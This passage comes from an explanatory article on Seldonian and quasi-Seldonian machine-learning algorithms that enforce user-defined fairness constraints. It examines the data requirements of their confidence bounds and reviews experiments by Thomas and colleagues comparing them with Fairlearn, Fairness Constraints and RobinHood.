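If a route uses its own confidence bound, the designer has to prove that bound separately. The parser's general rules require 1,789 people per group to verify the lender's ten-point limit, about 19% more than the roughly 1,506 that a bound designed for absolute differences would need. But the special bound isn't valid for every formula, and software that applied it to the wrong one could return unacceptable models too often. The choice of inequality has a much larger effect on the data required, since the t-test needs only about 570 people per group for the same rule.

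Routing also has limits that checking cannot remove. The software may fail to recognise an easy formula written in an unusual form. For example, min(p − 0.1, p − 0.2) ≤ 0 looks like an "or" of two conditions, but it only means p is at most 0.2.

A more serious limit is that one model has to satisfy all of a user's constraints. If a lender enters four simple rules and one difficult one, the software can't train a separate model for each, so it has to send the whole set to the general search or find a way to combine the methods. Levesque and Brachman saw the same difficulty in hybrid reasoning systems, where specialized components have to work together without interfering with each other.

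### What the experiments measured

The regression experiment on the 43,303 Brazilian students allowed a gap of at most 0.05 grade points, on a scale from 0 to 4, between the average errors for women and men. Linear regression produced a gap of 0.28 points in favour of men, and a neural network and a random forest each produced one of 0.27. The basic quasi-Seldonian algorithm reduced the gap to 0.03, but its mean squared error was slightly higher than that of the standard methods.

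Penalties worked only with the right weight. Linear regression with a penalty weight of 0.1 still had a gap of 0.26, while a weight of 1 reduced it to 0.04. When Thomas and colleagues added the weaker penalty to the quasi-Seldonian algorithm, the gap stayed at 0.03 despite the poorly chosen weight, because the behavioural constraint still applied.

The algorithm returned a model in every run, but the runs were almost identical because Thomas and colleagues left out one student at a time and trained on the other 43,302. The result shows that this data set was large enough for this constraint, but the runs don't count as 43,303 independent tests of a 95% guarantee.

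The classification experiment is a better test of flexibility. The task was to predict whether a student's average would be at least 3.0, and users could type a formula for what they considered unfair. Thomas and colleagues tried five definitions, with these limits:

| Definition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Ratio of at least 0.8 |
| Demographic parity | Gap of at most 0.15 |
| Equal opportunity | Gap of at most 0.2 |
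| Equalised odds | Gap of at most 0.35 |
| Predictive equality | Gap of at most 0.2 |

For each definition and amount of data, they ran 250 trials with δ = 0.05. The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms each broke the limit in fewer than 5% of trials in every case. With small samples, these two algorithms sometimes returned few models, or inaccurate ones. With enough data, they returned models consistently, with accuracy comparable to that of the best alternatives, which were often unfair. Standard classifiers usually broke the limits at every sample size.

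These limits are looser than many users would want. Participants in the study by Luo and colleagues chose differences of up to ten points. For a model with a true gap of five points, tightening a limit from 20 points to ten would take about nine times as much data.

Thomas and colleagues also ran two methods designed for fairness, Fairlearn (the reductions method) and Fairness Constraints (the covariance method of Zafar and colleagues). Each broke at least one of the five limits too often. The UMass group attributes these failures partly to the flexible interface, because only the group's own algorithm could enforce whichever definition of fairness the user chose.

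That explanation is right for some of the failures. The Fairlearn code covered demographic parity and equalised odds, so Thomas and colleagues used equalised odds as a substitute for the other three definitions. Even when Fairlearn enforces equalised odds perfectly, the model can violate the definition it replaced. In the earlier example with 1,000 women and 1,000 men, a model with identical error rates for both groups approved 830 women and 550 men, a ratio of 0.66, which is below the 0.8 that disparate impact requires.

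It can't explain the rest. Equalised odds includes equal opportunity and predictive equality, so enforcing this substitute strictly should have been enough for both. One of the three tolerances Thomas and colleagues tried was 1.0, which rules nothing out because two rates can't differ by more than that. Fairlearn also often broke the limit on small samples when it enforced demographic parity directly, and Fairness Constraints did the same for disparate impact, the definition it was designed for. These methods had no held-out safety test and always returned a model, whereas a Seldonian algorithm could return NSF.

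The experiments with RobinHood covered a wider range of rules. According to the abstract in the NeurIPS proceedings, they included a tutoring system tested in a user study with several custom definitions of fairness, loan decisions on the German credit data, and predictions of reoffending on data released by ProPublica. The paper reports that in all three, RobinHood's policies were fair and their performance was "competitive" with that of other bandit algorithms.

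However, the black-box search that lets RobinHood accept so many rules may not extend to larger problems. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* describes this search as hard to apply to large data sets with many features.

Hoag and colleagues used the toolkit to predict synthetic house prices from house size, and limited how much accuracy could differ between two zip codes. The toolkit returned no models until it had about 1,000 records. Its models were less accurate than ordinary linear regression but never broke the limit, while linear regression always did. Hoag and colleagues chose this example to show the possible drawbacks, and they note that accuracy often falls much less on real data. Ordinary regression had neither a constraint nor a safety test, so the comparison shows the effect of adding both. It doesn't show whether a narrower interface would have needed less data or lost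 less accuracy.

### Separating flexibility from the safety test

The student classification experiment changed two things at once:

| | No safety test | Safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted method | Fairlearn, Fairness Constraints | Not tried |
| Flexible method | Not tried | Seldonian classification |

Comparing the two methods in the right-hand column would show how much a more flexible interface weakens the algorithm. Thomas and colleagues suggest building the missing method by using Fairlearn inside a Seldonian algorithm that rejects models likely to be too unfair.

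Suppose both methods enforce equalised odds, which both accept, with the same held-out data, confidence bound and δ. The safety test provably keeps both violation rates at or below δ, so comparing those rates would reveal little about the effect of flexibility. It would be more useful to measure how much data each method needs before it usually returns a model, and how accurate its models are.

Fairlearn would need two adjustments. It returns a random mixture of models, so the safety test would have to average the mixture's probability of approving each applicant. These probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality still applies. Fairlearn would also have to train to a stricter limit than the user's. If the user allows a gap of 20 points and the safety test has a margin of four, Fairlearn should train to a gap of about 16.

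The same 250 trials per setting would be enough to detect a fairly large effect. If one method returned a model in 90% of trials and the other in 80%, the difference would be about three times its standard error.

A restricted method would probably also need a lot of data to pass the safety test. *SNPL* (2025), a paper on choosing among a large but finite set of policies, reports that when researchers split their data, the policy that looks safe on one part often fails to meet the guarantee on the other. Testing every policy on all the data avoids the split but requires a correction for multiple tests, which makes the results very conservative. Both problems can arise with a single fixed constraint, so some of the data that flexible algorithms need may be required to certify any model at all.
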